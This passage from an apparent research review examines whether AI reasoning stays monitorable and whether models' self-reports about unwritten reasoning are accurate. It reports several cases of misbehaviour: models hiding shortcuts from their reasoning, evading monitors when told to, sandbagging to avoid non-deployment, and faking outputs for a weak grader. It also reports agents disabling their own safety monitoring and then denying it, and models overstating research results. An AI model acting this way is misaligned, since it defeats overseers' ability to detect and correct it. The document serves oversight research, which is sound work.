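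Training can make omissions more common. Suppose a developer penalizes a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applies the penalty to its written reasoning too. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking them without mentioning them. In the second case, anyone who judges the training by the written reasoning will overestimate how well the penalty worked. Self-reports have the same weakness, because penalizing a model for admitting something may reduce its admissions without changing its behavior.

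OpenAI has accidentally graded the written reasoning of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. An OpenAI experiment by Guan and colleagues shows how evaluations might miss such effects. They deliberately penalized a model for mentioning three topics in its reasoning, including cheating on its tasks, and monitorability fell in only one of 13 evaluations, and only slightly. When they rewarded another model for making its reasoning generally uninformative, monitorability clearly fell, and some of the reasoning shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel".

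### The decline in 2026

At the end of 2025, OpenAI saw little sign of a general decline in monitorability, which had held up through large-scale reinforcement learning of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. Astra's results in September were a clear break from this pattern.

When the monitor read only the reasoning, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing or nothing at all. The gap was particularly large at the medium effort setting, where Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's. When Astra wrote at length, the gap was much smaller.

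Astra's wording was also less frank than Sol's. On the impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as routine work to organize the code into modules. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found Astra's reasoning more compressed than earlier models', with more unclear phrases, but could still generally follow it.

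An apparent decline can be a statistical artefact. OpenAI's 2025 results seemed to show that one model's reasoning was becoming less revealing about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Guan and colleagues later traced this to noise. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, so the monitor had little to detect, and random variation in the answers looked like an effect. The researchers now use some of the samples to decide whether there is an effect worth scoring and the rest to calculate the score. OpenAI used this method for Astra, so the same mistake is unlikely to explain the later fall.

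Two other measurements, controllability and the no-writing time horizon, moved sharply in the same direction, though neither measures monitorability directly. The no-writing time horizon is the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model solves 50% of the time without writing any reasoning.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-writing time horizon on maths, UK AISI | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes | – |
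| Controllability, OpenAI (750 to 1,250 tokens of reasoning) | 60.9% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| Controllability, UK AISI | 93% | 48% | – |

AISI cautioned that the 30.9 minutes might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems during training and remembered the answers. In a later report, AISI put the figure at about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 for the best earlier model it had tested, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

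*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar outside estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour. It draws on 37 sets of tasks, many of them outside maths. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of them, which left too few hard tasks to locate its limit. A standard curve fitted to the short-answer results gave an implausible two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail them all, and got about 19 minutes. The estimate therefore depends partly on that assumption, which is reasonable because Astra still did badly on some short puzzles such as sudoku.

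The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. By the same method, Astra's horizon at 80% reliability was only about a minute and a half. It can sometimes do a long piece of work silently, but not reliably. That is still worrying for a monitor, because a model on a long task may get many chances to try. Horizons have also grown faster than these researchers expected. Their earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

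OpenAI measures controllability by pairing ordinary test questions with instructions about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In one case, it told three models to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol discussed the question anyway, but Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The question was short and factual, and AISI found that control weakens considerably over longer reasoning.

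High controllability is more a warning sign than a measurement of lost monitorability. Across 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability depended on how the model had to change its reasoning and which monitorability test the researchers used. A model that can disguise its reasoning also may not do so without being prompted. In tests where the models were told to evade their monitors, Astra succeeded considerably more often than Sol.

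AISI has seen the change in several models, not only Astra. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

### What drives the decline

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines what causes these changes in the same two properties, the ability to work without writing and controllability. It found that some changes of architecture increase the ability to work without writing, and so does lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model after the initial training on text and before reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of ten is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between ten equally likely tokens.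 Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase controllability.

OpenAI calls the two properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

The effect of perplexity is the hardest to avoid. A developer can decide against a loop or use less model-generated text, but it can hardly improve a base model without lowering perplexity, which is the purpose of the initial training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading labs to publish how their models' no-writing time horizons vary with perplexity. This would help with forecasting, because a developer can measure a base model's perplexity before training the model to reason.

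The decline might be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This improved monitorability in all three models tested, one made less monitorable by compression, another by training against a monitor and the third by training on synthetic documents. The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. But it does train the reasoning directly, which OpenAI tries to avoid. A model could also learn to write reasoning that fits its answer but leaves out an improper influence, as Astra's did in the medical test.

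### The falling baseline

If written reasoning keeps getting less informative, "as good as written reasoning" becomes an easier standard for self-reports to meet. Suppose a monitor reading the reasoning catches 90% of an older model's cheating, 70% of the current model's and 50% of the next model's, while each model discloses 60% of its cheating when asked to report on itself. The self-reports would fall short of the standard for the first two models but meet it for the third, even though they hadn't improved and still left 40% of the cheating undisclosed.

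A developer can also make this kind of relative standard easier to meet. Models reveal less at low effort settings because they write less, so a developer could make the comparison at a setting where its model writes very little. It could also choose a design that makes the model's writing less informative, then show that self-reports do just as well. If a model writes no reasoning, its self-reports can't be compared with written reasoning of its own.

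A relative bar is useful when a developer is going to run a particular model anyway, because the developer should then use whichever source of evidence catches more, or both. But even the better source may catch too little for the work the model does.

A developer could instead fix the bar at the level of an earlier model. OpenAI has published results from its full suite for models going back to o3, so it could require a future model's self-reports to reveal as much as GPT-5's written reasoning did. That bar wouldn't drop if written reasoning later became less revealing. A developer whose model fell short might also be able to meet the bar without self-reports, by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI found that such a model can roughly match a larger one at low effort and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

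The fixed bar would need updating as monitors and models change. The score depends on the monitor as well as the model, and OpenAI used GPT-5 as the monitor in 2025 but GPT-5.6 Sol for Astra. A fair comparison would test the old reasoning and the new reports with equally capable monitors. If newer models misbehave less often in the old tests, experimenters will also have fewer cases to score and will need new tests of similar difficulty. Guan and colleagues promise to report monitorability results in future system cards, but only while monitoring written reasoning remains an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. OpenAI could therefore stop publishing these results just when it starts to rely on something else.

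A deeper objection is that nobody showed the earlier level of monitorability to be safe. Guan and colleagues called most of the models they tested "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". A miss rate that was tolerable when a model could only fix a function in a program may be too high when it can run a company's computer systems for a week.

An absolute bar is based on the harm a missed case could do. It might require that reports miss no more than one serious cheat in a thousand, regardless of how many any model's written reasoning would reveal. Of the three bars, only this one becomes stricter as models take on more dangerous work, and it is the right one for high-stakes uses. It is also the hardest to set, because researchers have not agreed on how much monitorability is enough. Until they do, the monitorability of an earlier model with more readable reasoning is a sensible minimum.

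Written reasoning might itself fail an absolute bar, and Astra's may already do so for some uses. That would not justify accepting self-reports that also fail it. The developer would need other safeguards, or would have to keep the model away from work where a missed cheat could do serious harm.

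## How accurate are models' accounts of reasoning they did not write down?

Whichever standard a developer chooses, it needs to know how often self-reports are wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the best-known error, which occurred when Claude, the company's model, added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Researchers traced the model's computation and found two parallel paths. One estimated the approximate total and the other computed the exact last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude instead described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

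That account was plausible and the answer was right, so nobody could have caught the mistake by checking the sum. Claude had presumably learned the explanation from the many descriptions of addition in its training text, which contains no description of its own layers. It had no apparent reason to deceive anyone. A model can therefore be wrong about its silent reasoning without lying, and training it to be honest may not help if it doesn't know the truth. But we can't estimate an error rate from this single example.

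### Noticing an inserted concept

To measure how often a model's reports are wrong, experimenters have to know what was in the network when the model gave them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) solved this problem by putting a known concept into the network, a method called concept injection. Anthropic first published these experiments in October 2025.

For each of 50 random words, Lindsey asked the model to talk about the word and recorded the network's internal numbers just before it replied. Lindsey then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represented that word. In the test, Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a thought into its network, added the pattern at one layer, and asked whether the model detected anything. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and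 reported the injection before mentioning the word. The last condition matters because a model that had already started talking about oceans, for example, could guess the answer from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. Its miss rate, the share of cases with something to disclose in which the report doesn't disclose it, was therefore about 80%. In some failures, the concept still visibly affected the reply. After "ocean" was injected, the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

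The false-alarm rate, which is how often the model reports something when there is nothing to disclose, was much better. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also tested whether the injected patterns simply made the model say yes more often, by injecting them while it answered unrelated yes-or-no questions, and found no such effect.

However, the low false-alarm rate depended on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, it answered yes 20% of the time with nothing injected and 42% with a concept injected. Only 2 of the 50 replies under injection suggested that it had noticed the concept. A monitor usually won't know what to ask about, so its questions will probably be similarly vague.

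Training after the initial stage also made a large difference. Some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests often reported injections that hadn't happened. Base models were no more likely to report an injection when there was one than when there wasn't. A developer would therefore need to remeasure these rates whenever it changed that later training.

A monitor wants to know whether a model meant to do something, and another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing this. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked about it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the network's earlier states, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its account of its intentions apparently drew on those earlier states and not only on the text. That is encouraging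 for a monitor asking the coding agent why it added three odd lines, but the experiment also shows that a model can sincerely claim an intention that someone else planted.

### Replications and doubts

Other researchers have since reproduced the basic effect in openly released models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept into Qwen-32B only while it processed the first turn of a conversation. The injection had stopped by the time the model answered, so any sign of it had to come from what the network had stored. The paper also examined the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, which can reveal a signal too weak to change the words it chooses.

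*Latent Introspection* also cites an experiment in which removing the internal patterns associated with refusing requests raised detection of injections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Models may therefore detect more than they report, perhaps because training discourages claims to have inner states. If so, some of the misses are failures to report a detected injection, and a developer could reduce them by accepting more false alarms.

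Noticing an injection is also easier than identifying it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that the two abilities are separable, and that models often detect an anomaly but make up its content. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that the wrong guesses are often common words. Lindsey saw something similar in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained not to refuse. When it falsely reported an injection, it most often named "apple" and "elephant".

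*Can LLMs Introspect?* also questions what detection consists of. A model might represent its own internal state and report on that, or it might just react to something irregular and report the irregularity, as a person can sense that a sentence is odd without knowing anything about how their own mind works. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points to evidence for the second, simpler explanation, since models can't reliably tell a change to their internal states from a change to the text they are reading.

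The simpler explanation would make self-reports less useful for monitoring. A model might notice an injected concept because it is foreign to the network. A plan to fake a repair would come from the model's own reasoning, so the model might not detect anything unusual. Lindsey also cautions that the experiment puts models in an unnatural situation and that it's unclear how the results apply to normal use.

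### The same test in looped models

*Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) tested whether looped models are better at registering their internal state because they process it repeatedly. It ran Ouro, a small looped model, with between one and eight loops and injected concepts at each loop in turn, with 64 trials for each of 50 concepts. Ouro was more likely to detect concepts injected near the end, but it got better at naming them only when they were injected in the final loop.

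This could mean that a looped model can report on its last loop but not on the earlier ones, where much of the hidden work happens. But Chen and colleagues may have measured how long an injected concept lasts as well as how well Ouro can report it. Wang and Reid (2026) found in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* that Ouro rebuilds much of its working content from the original input in every loop, so an early injection can be gone before the model answers.

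When Wang and Reid maintained their injections through Ouro's remaining loops, the injected concept became the model's most likely next word 31% of the time. They also tested Huginn, the looped model built by Geiping and colleagues, where none of 97 injected concepts reached the top 100 candidates for the next word. An ordinary model ten times the size of Ouro also failed the test. That failure seems to conflict with the signals in *Latent Introspection*, though the two studies used different models and ways of injecting and scoring.

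Huginn did far better on an easier task. When it had already worked out a concept and was about to output it, the researchers swapped in another concept, and the replacement appeared among the top five candidate words in 124 of 126 trials. This shows that Huginn's internal state strongly controls its next word, but not that Huginn can answer a question about that state.

Ouro's advantage may come from its training. Its developers trained the state at the end of every loop to be convertible into a word, whereas Huginn's developers did this only for the final output. Wang and Reid found that nothing else they tested predicted success at reporting an injected concept. However, they compared only one model of each kind, and the models also differed in size and training data. If Wang and Reid are right, developers can partly choose how much a looped model can report, and those who want to rely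 on self-reports should make that choice before training.

### Training a model to explain its choices

Training can greatly improve a model's performance on the injection test. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that researchers trained specifically to detect injections, and which caught 95.5% of them with no false alarms. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* uses a detector trained this way to check that its own test is sensitive enough, and reports a d′ of 5.15 on patterns the model hadn't seen in training. d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average responses to real and sham trials. With the threshold halfway between those averages, a d′ of 5.15 corresponds to catching about 99.5% of injections with a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%.

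*Can LLMs Introspect?* summarises two studies in which other researchers trained models to report on themselves. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) first trained new preferences into models, then trained the models to describe their preferences more accurately. The second design lets experimenters check a model's stated reasons against the preferences they trained into it. If they have trained a model to give quiet more weight than natural light when choosing a flat, they know it should name quiet as the more important factor.

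A good result on that test would show that a model can name a lasting cause of its choices. The model might have learned this as a fact about itself, the way people know they prefer coffee to tea, without any access to how it made a particular choice. But a monitor investigating a suspicious edit needs to know what caused that edit.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises the related objection that all such training may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. The source of the ability doesn't matter to a developer as long as the reports are accurate, including in cases the training didn't cover. A mechanism that only detects injections would be no use for describing a plan.

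There is some evidence that training a model to be honest about one subject makes it more honest about others. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more likely to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests. *Split Personality Training* itself trains a small set of extra parameters to report honestly. The developer switches these off while the model does its main work and on for the report. Honesty training therefore can't make the model worse at its main work or alter the behaviour it is supposed to report, which would otherwise be a concern.

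### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the most developed attempt to train models to make honest admissions. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession on request. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals that its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

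During training, the answer and the confession earn separate rewards. One grader scores the answer on the usual criteria, such as correctness and helpfulness. Another scores the confession only for honesty, and its score never affects the reward for the answer. If the coding agent earned full marks by supplying the three expected dates, it would keep those marks after admitting the trick and earn a further reward for the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the arrangement to an anonymous tip line that a model can use to turn itself in.

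A model could still try to fool the second grader. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually earn more reward, because cheating is easy to prove once the model has pointed it out. Confessing earns more on average whenever the grader is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial, for example if it accepts 90% of true admissions and 50% of false denials.

An OpenAI experiment supports this argument. The model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and a weak grader that was bad at counting scored the results. The model learned to print the required count after each sentence, whatever the true length, and the grader often accepted it. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, and by the end the model reported nearly all of its failures.

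The argument is weaker when a grader can't recognise the misbehaviour. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that if a model says its work is fine, checking that claim can be as hard as checking the work. If the grader accepted 97% of false denials, the model would gain nothing by confessing unless the grader accepted even more of the true admissions. Unwritten reasoning is especially likely to cause this problem. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, the grader works from the request, the answer and the confession. It could check a statement about what the answer contains, but it could judge a statement about unwritten reasoning only by whether it sounds right.

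OpenAI's headline result is a false-negative rate of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The rate counts the runs in which the model misbehaved and did not confess, as a share of all runs, including those in which it behaved well. The share of misbehaviour that the model did not confess would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half the runs, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

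*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives enough detail to calculate the miss rate and false-alarm rate for one type of test. Across five evaluations of hallucination, in which models make up false information, the model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of runs and hallucinated without confessing in 2.9%, so the miss rate was 2.9 / (39.2 + 2.9), or about 7%. The model confessed to a hallucination it hadn't produced in 11% of runs and correctly reported none in 42.2%, so the false-alarm rate was 11 / (11 + 42.2), or about 21%. Both rates are approximate because the four shares add up to only 95.3%. Together, the rates give a score of about 0.74 on OpenAI's monitorability measure.

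The results vary widely by test. The figure for hacking below comes from eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*.

| Type of test | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, five evaluations | about 7% | about 21% |
| Some hacking tests | just over 10% | – |
| Word-count tasks with a weak grader, at the end of training | near zero | low |
| Worst of 12 evaluations | over 50% | – |

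OpenAI found that nearly all the misses came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but a monitor that relies on the confession would still miss the failure. Claude's account of its addition shows that a model can also be confused about its silent reasoning.

The rate of false confessions also depends heavily on the model. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports results from AuditBench, a set of tests for particular traits, such as inventing citations or self-promotion. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions might have been partly true, since models sometimes invent citations without being trained to.

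### Admitting an act without giving the reason

The 2026 follow-up by Barak and colleagues compares confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective. The exception was tests for sandbagging, in which the model learns that its developer won't deploy it if it scores above 50%, and so has a reason to answer badly on purpose. After training, it often admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit.

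Barak and colleagues treat many of these as borderline cases. But the missing reason is the most important part for a monitor, because a model that gets questions wrong may be weak at the subject, or it may be deceiving its developer to influence a decision.

They also ran a monitor on OpenAI's monitorability tests, giving it the confession either alongside the written reasoning or in place of it. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with written reasoning, although confessions improved some scores. The researchers weren't surprised, because many of the tests ask whether a hint or a bias influenced the answer, while a confession covers whether the model broke its instructions. This is a fair defence of confessions as a way to find rule-breaking, but it also means they are poorly suited to revealing influences that nobody has made a rule about, which is one of the main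 uses of written reasoning. Barak and colleagues themselves warn that a model may answer honestly about what it was asked and leave out what nobody thought to ask.

OpenAI reports that confessions still work when the model writes no reasoning before its answer. This is the most relevant result for a developer thinking of giving up written reasoning, since it shows that the model can admit a failure without it. But a grader could judge these failures from the answer, so the model may have found them by rereading its answer, as another model could have done.

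If a model has useful access to its own internal states, it should be better at confessing to its own work than at assessing the same kind of work by another model. Barak and colleagues suggest an experiment to compare the two, which would help to settle the question, but they had not run it when they wrote in January 2026.

### Denials and inflated reports in use

News reports about agents doing real work are less encouraging than the results of confession training. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents running on OpenAI's models weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during their tasks, and that one of them later denied it. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the tasks were internal coding work and that OpenAI did not consider these incidents its most severe.

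One false denial doesn't give a miss rate, because nobody has published how often agents told the truth in similar situations. It's also unclear whether the agent lied or was mistaken about what it had done. Still, the incident shows that a false denial can happen in ordinary work, without an experimenter provoking it. OpenAI could compare the denial with what the agent had done.

Also in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that models given research tasks overstated their results in their write-ups. Here too, a reader could check the write-ups against the experiments.

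Both errors made the model look better than it was. In OpenAI's hallucination tests, by contrast, false confessions were nearly four times as common as missed ones. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but this is the pattern to expect if a model is under pressure to please in its ordinary reports but not in its confessions. An error rate measured in confessions may therefore not apply to the summaries an agent writes for its users.

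### Asking for the silent steps

Very little of this evidence concerns latent reasoning over several steps. Confessions are mostly about what a model did. Injection tests are about a single concept, even in looped models. Claude did reason silently to compute its sum, and its account of that reasoning was wrong, but the whole computation fit in one pass through the network.

In the closest study, *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026), Zhao, Cao and colleagues trained small models to reason silently in the same way as Coconut, and then to translate their silent steps into written ones. The models don't see the original question while they translate, so they have to get the content from the silent steps. This avoids one weakness of Claude's account of addition, which Claude could have given without consulting its internal states.

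The silent steps helped solve problems. On grade-school maths, a model with a billion parameters got 42.5% right with six silent steps, compared with 10.3% when it was limited to six written tokens. It got 64.1% right when it could write out its reasoning, which took over 150 tokens a question.

The researchers tested the translations on a larger model that answers questions about images. They first compared each translation with the reasoning supplied in the training dataset. This comparison measures how well the model reproduces a good explanation, which may differ from what its network did. In the addition example, Claude's account would have fully matched the explanation in a school textbook.

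Zhao and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 1, how well each translation agreed with the model's final answer. The best version averaged 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take this gap as a sign that the translations reflect real reasoning.

The gap could equally be a warning that the translations are least accurate when the model's reasoning goes wrong, which is when a monitor most needs them. An accurate account of a mistaken calculation should lead to the mistaken answer, so agreement should be about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Agreement may have been lower for wrong answers because training rewarded the model for reproducing reasoning that leads to the correct answer, which could have taught it to give a sound explanation even when its own reasoning had gone wrong. Or the silent steps may have been sound, and the model made its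 mistake after them. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

No published study appears to have asked a latent-reasoning model to describe its unwritten steps and then checked the description against the steps its network took. Wang and Reid's work suggests what such a description would have to include. They asked Ouro which currency a boot-shaped country used before 2002, and it correctly answered the Italian lira. Inside the network, signs of "euro" peaked in the second loop and then weakened, while signs of "Italy" grew stronger in every loop. Wang and Reid did not ask Ouro to describe these steps, but a full description would mention that the euro was an early candidate that later weakened.

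The table sets out what a developer can reasonably conclude from these results about each kind of report.

| What the model reports | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| That it notices something in its internal state | Some models can do this, but without special training they miss most injected concepts. A positive report deserves investigation, while a negative one is weak evidence that nothing is there. |
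| What caused its choice | Training can improve reports of lasting preferences. Reports of what influenced a particular answer remain unreliable, and confessions are often less useful for this than written reasoning. |
| That it did something wrong | A model trained to confess often admits failures that a grader can check, even without written reasoning. Miss rates range from near zero to over half, depending on the test, so a developer can use confessions as an extra alarm but not as proof of good behaviour. |
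| The chain of silent steps it took | Small models can turn their silent steps into plausible text. Nobody has shown that the text is accurate, so a developer has no basis yet for relying on it. |

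## How can a report be checked when the reasoning itself cannot be read?

When a model's written reasoning isn't available, a developer can check its self-report against four other things: a flaw that experimenters planted, the text the same model writes when it reasons in words, its behaviour when the task changes, and the numbers inside the network. These are listed in order of how sure a grader can be of the right answer. Planted flaws come first because the experimenters know what they planted, but they are also the most artificial cases, so a developer can't rely on them alone.

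### Flaws that someone planted

In a known-answer test of this kind, experimenters train a model to have a particular goal or bad habit, then see whether its reports reveal it. Researchers often run the test as an auditing game, in which one team plants the flaw and another tries to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early game in which three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Such games are hard to repeat because players who have learned the answer can't play again.

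AuditBench replaces the human players with an AI investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each habit using either example conversations or documents describing it. They also trained the models not to confess, in two different ways, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The investigator questions a model and submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right.

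The results depended heavily on the training method. Averaged across the investigator's tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that learned the habit from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 habits, so a developer that used only one method could get a good or poor result for the same flaws, depending on which it chose.

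Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested self-reports more directly. They planted known habits in hundreds of copies of Llama and trained one small set of extra parameters, an adapter, that makes any copy describe its own habit. When they attached it to the 56 AuditBench models, which they hadn't used in training, it produced at least some correct reports for 50 of them. An investigator that could read the reports succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best method at 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for a tool that gives the model many scraps of raw text to continue, so asking the model about itself was only slightly better than a good method that doesn't.

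The adapter is also unreliable. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested it on seven habits planted in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its success rate ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the habit and the details of training. Where it failed completely, over 95% of its reports confidently described the wrong habit. The paper's own method trains a separate adapter for each model, using the data that gave the model its habit. It produced correct reports for all seven habits and roughly halved the false ones. This method suits a developer checking the effects of a small extra dataset, but it's unclear how to apply it to a habit that a model could have picked up anywhere in its training.

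The great strength of a known-answer test is that it gives real miss rates and false-alarm rates. But a pass covers only the kinds of flaws that the experimenters planted, and it may show only that the model can name a habit, not the goal behind it. Shenoy and colleagues also tested a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scores its answers. Its 52 habits all served this goal. With the adapter attached, the model reported 16 of them but never the goal. These tests also used ordinary models, not latent-reasoning ones.

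### The same task in two modes

In a paired test, the developer runs the same task once with written reasoning and once with latent reasoning, then compares the model's report on the latent run with the reasoning it wrote in the other run. The test needs no planted flaw, so it can cover whatever the model does naturally, as long as the model can reason both ways.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained twelve small models that can each answer immediately, write out their steps or reason silently. All three modes used the same training data, but written reasoning still beat silent reasoning on grade-school maths, and silent reasoning was hardly better than answering immediately on logic puzzles. A paired test assumes that the same network does the same work in each mode, which was presumably not the case here.

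The assumption could mislead a developer in either direction. Suppose a coding agent's written reasoning shows it cheating on 20 of 100 tasks, and its reports after silent runs of the same tasks also admit to cheating on 20. The totals match, but only eight tasks are on both lists. The agent may have cheated on different tasks in the two modes and reported this truthfully, or it may have denied some cheating and confessed to some that never happened. Someone would have to read the code to tell which.

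Running each task many times with written reasoning and many times with silent reasoning helps separate chance variation from a consistent difference. If the agent cheats on a task in nine of ten written runs but admits to cheating after only one of ten silent runs, the silent runs should be examined more closely.

Agreement between the written reasoning and the report is weaker evidence than disagreement, because written reasoning also leaves things out. If neither mentions that the user's guess influenced a diagnosis, the report passes the test and the influence goes undetected. A paired test is therefore best at finding reports that reveal less than the written reasoning does.

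Nobody appears to have run a paired test on the self-reports of latent-reasoning models. Zhao and colleagues compared their models' translated steps with text from a training dataset, not with what the same model wrote when it reasoned in words. A developer that plans to give up written reasoning would have to run a paired test early, while it still has a version of the model that reasons well both with and without words.

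### Forecasts that can fail

In a prediction test, the report must include a prediction of what the model would do if some detail of the task were different. To check it, the experimenters change that detail and run fresh copies of the model. They don't need to know the true cause beforehand, because a claim about a cause implies something about what would happen without it. If the coding agent supplied the three delivery dates because those orders were genuine exceptions, it should supply them whether or not an automatic test checks those orders.

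Changing the input can also reveal when written reasoning looks sound but played no part in the decision it justifies, as Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues found in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026). A self-report could fail in the same way.

For a prediction test to be fair, the model has to commit to its forecast before anyone changes the task, and the experimenters have to run the test many times, because a model may behave differently each time. They should also ask a second model, which has seen only the task and the change, to make the same forecasts. If the second model does equally well, the first model's report may be a good guess about how such agents usually behave. The forecast would still be useful, but the developer could get it without a self-report.

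A hypothetical case shows how a report could pass a known-answer test but fail a prediction test. A developer trains a copy of the coding agent to enter the answers a test expects instead of fixing bugs, which is close to one of the 14 habits in AuditBench. When the developer asks the copy about its habits, it replies that it sometimes enters the answers a test expects. The report passes the known-answer test because it identifies the planted flaw.

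The developer then asks about the delivery-date function. The agent replies that it supplied the three dates because it couldn't find the fault, and predicts that it would repair the function properly if someone pointed the fault out. The developer points it out to 50 fresh copies, and 41 of them still supply the dates. When the developer also hides the file containing the expected dates, 46 of 50 copies repair the function, so the agent cheats because it can see the answers rather than because the repair is hard.

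So the report correctly described the habit but gave the wrong cause. A developer that believed it might have left the agent unsupervised on easy repairs, where the agent would have kept cheating.

Prediction tests can't always identify the motive. An agent might cheat to please its user or to keep its access to the company's software, and in both cases it might stop cheating if the automatic test were removed. To tell the motives apart, someone has to think of a change that would affect only one of them. That is harder if nobody has considered the true motive.

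### Comparing the report with the network

A developer can also compare a report with the network's internal numbers, for example by converting each silent step into the words it most resembles, or by training a probe, a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. This is the only check that uses the silent steps themselves. But finding a plausible step in the numbers doesn't show that the model used it. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found that patterns other researchers had taken as signs of silent reasoning also appeared in models built without it. One such model had fixed placeholders where a latent-reasoning model feeds back its internal state. Its internal numbers contained the expected intermediate results more often than those of a real latent-reasoning model, yet it solved 26.4% of the maths problems while the real one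 solved 41.8%. A match between a report and the decoded steps is therefore only supporting evidence until someone alters those steps and the answer changes accordingly.

### Two studies of small latent-reasoning models

The two studies closest to this problem both use internal evidence rather than a model's own reports. They are relevant because they measure how much an overseer can recover without the written reasoning.

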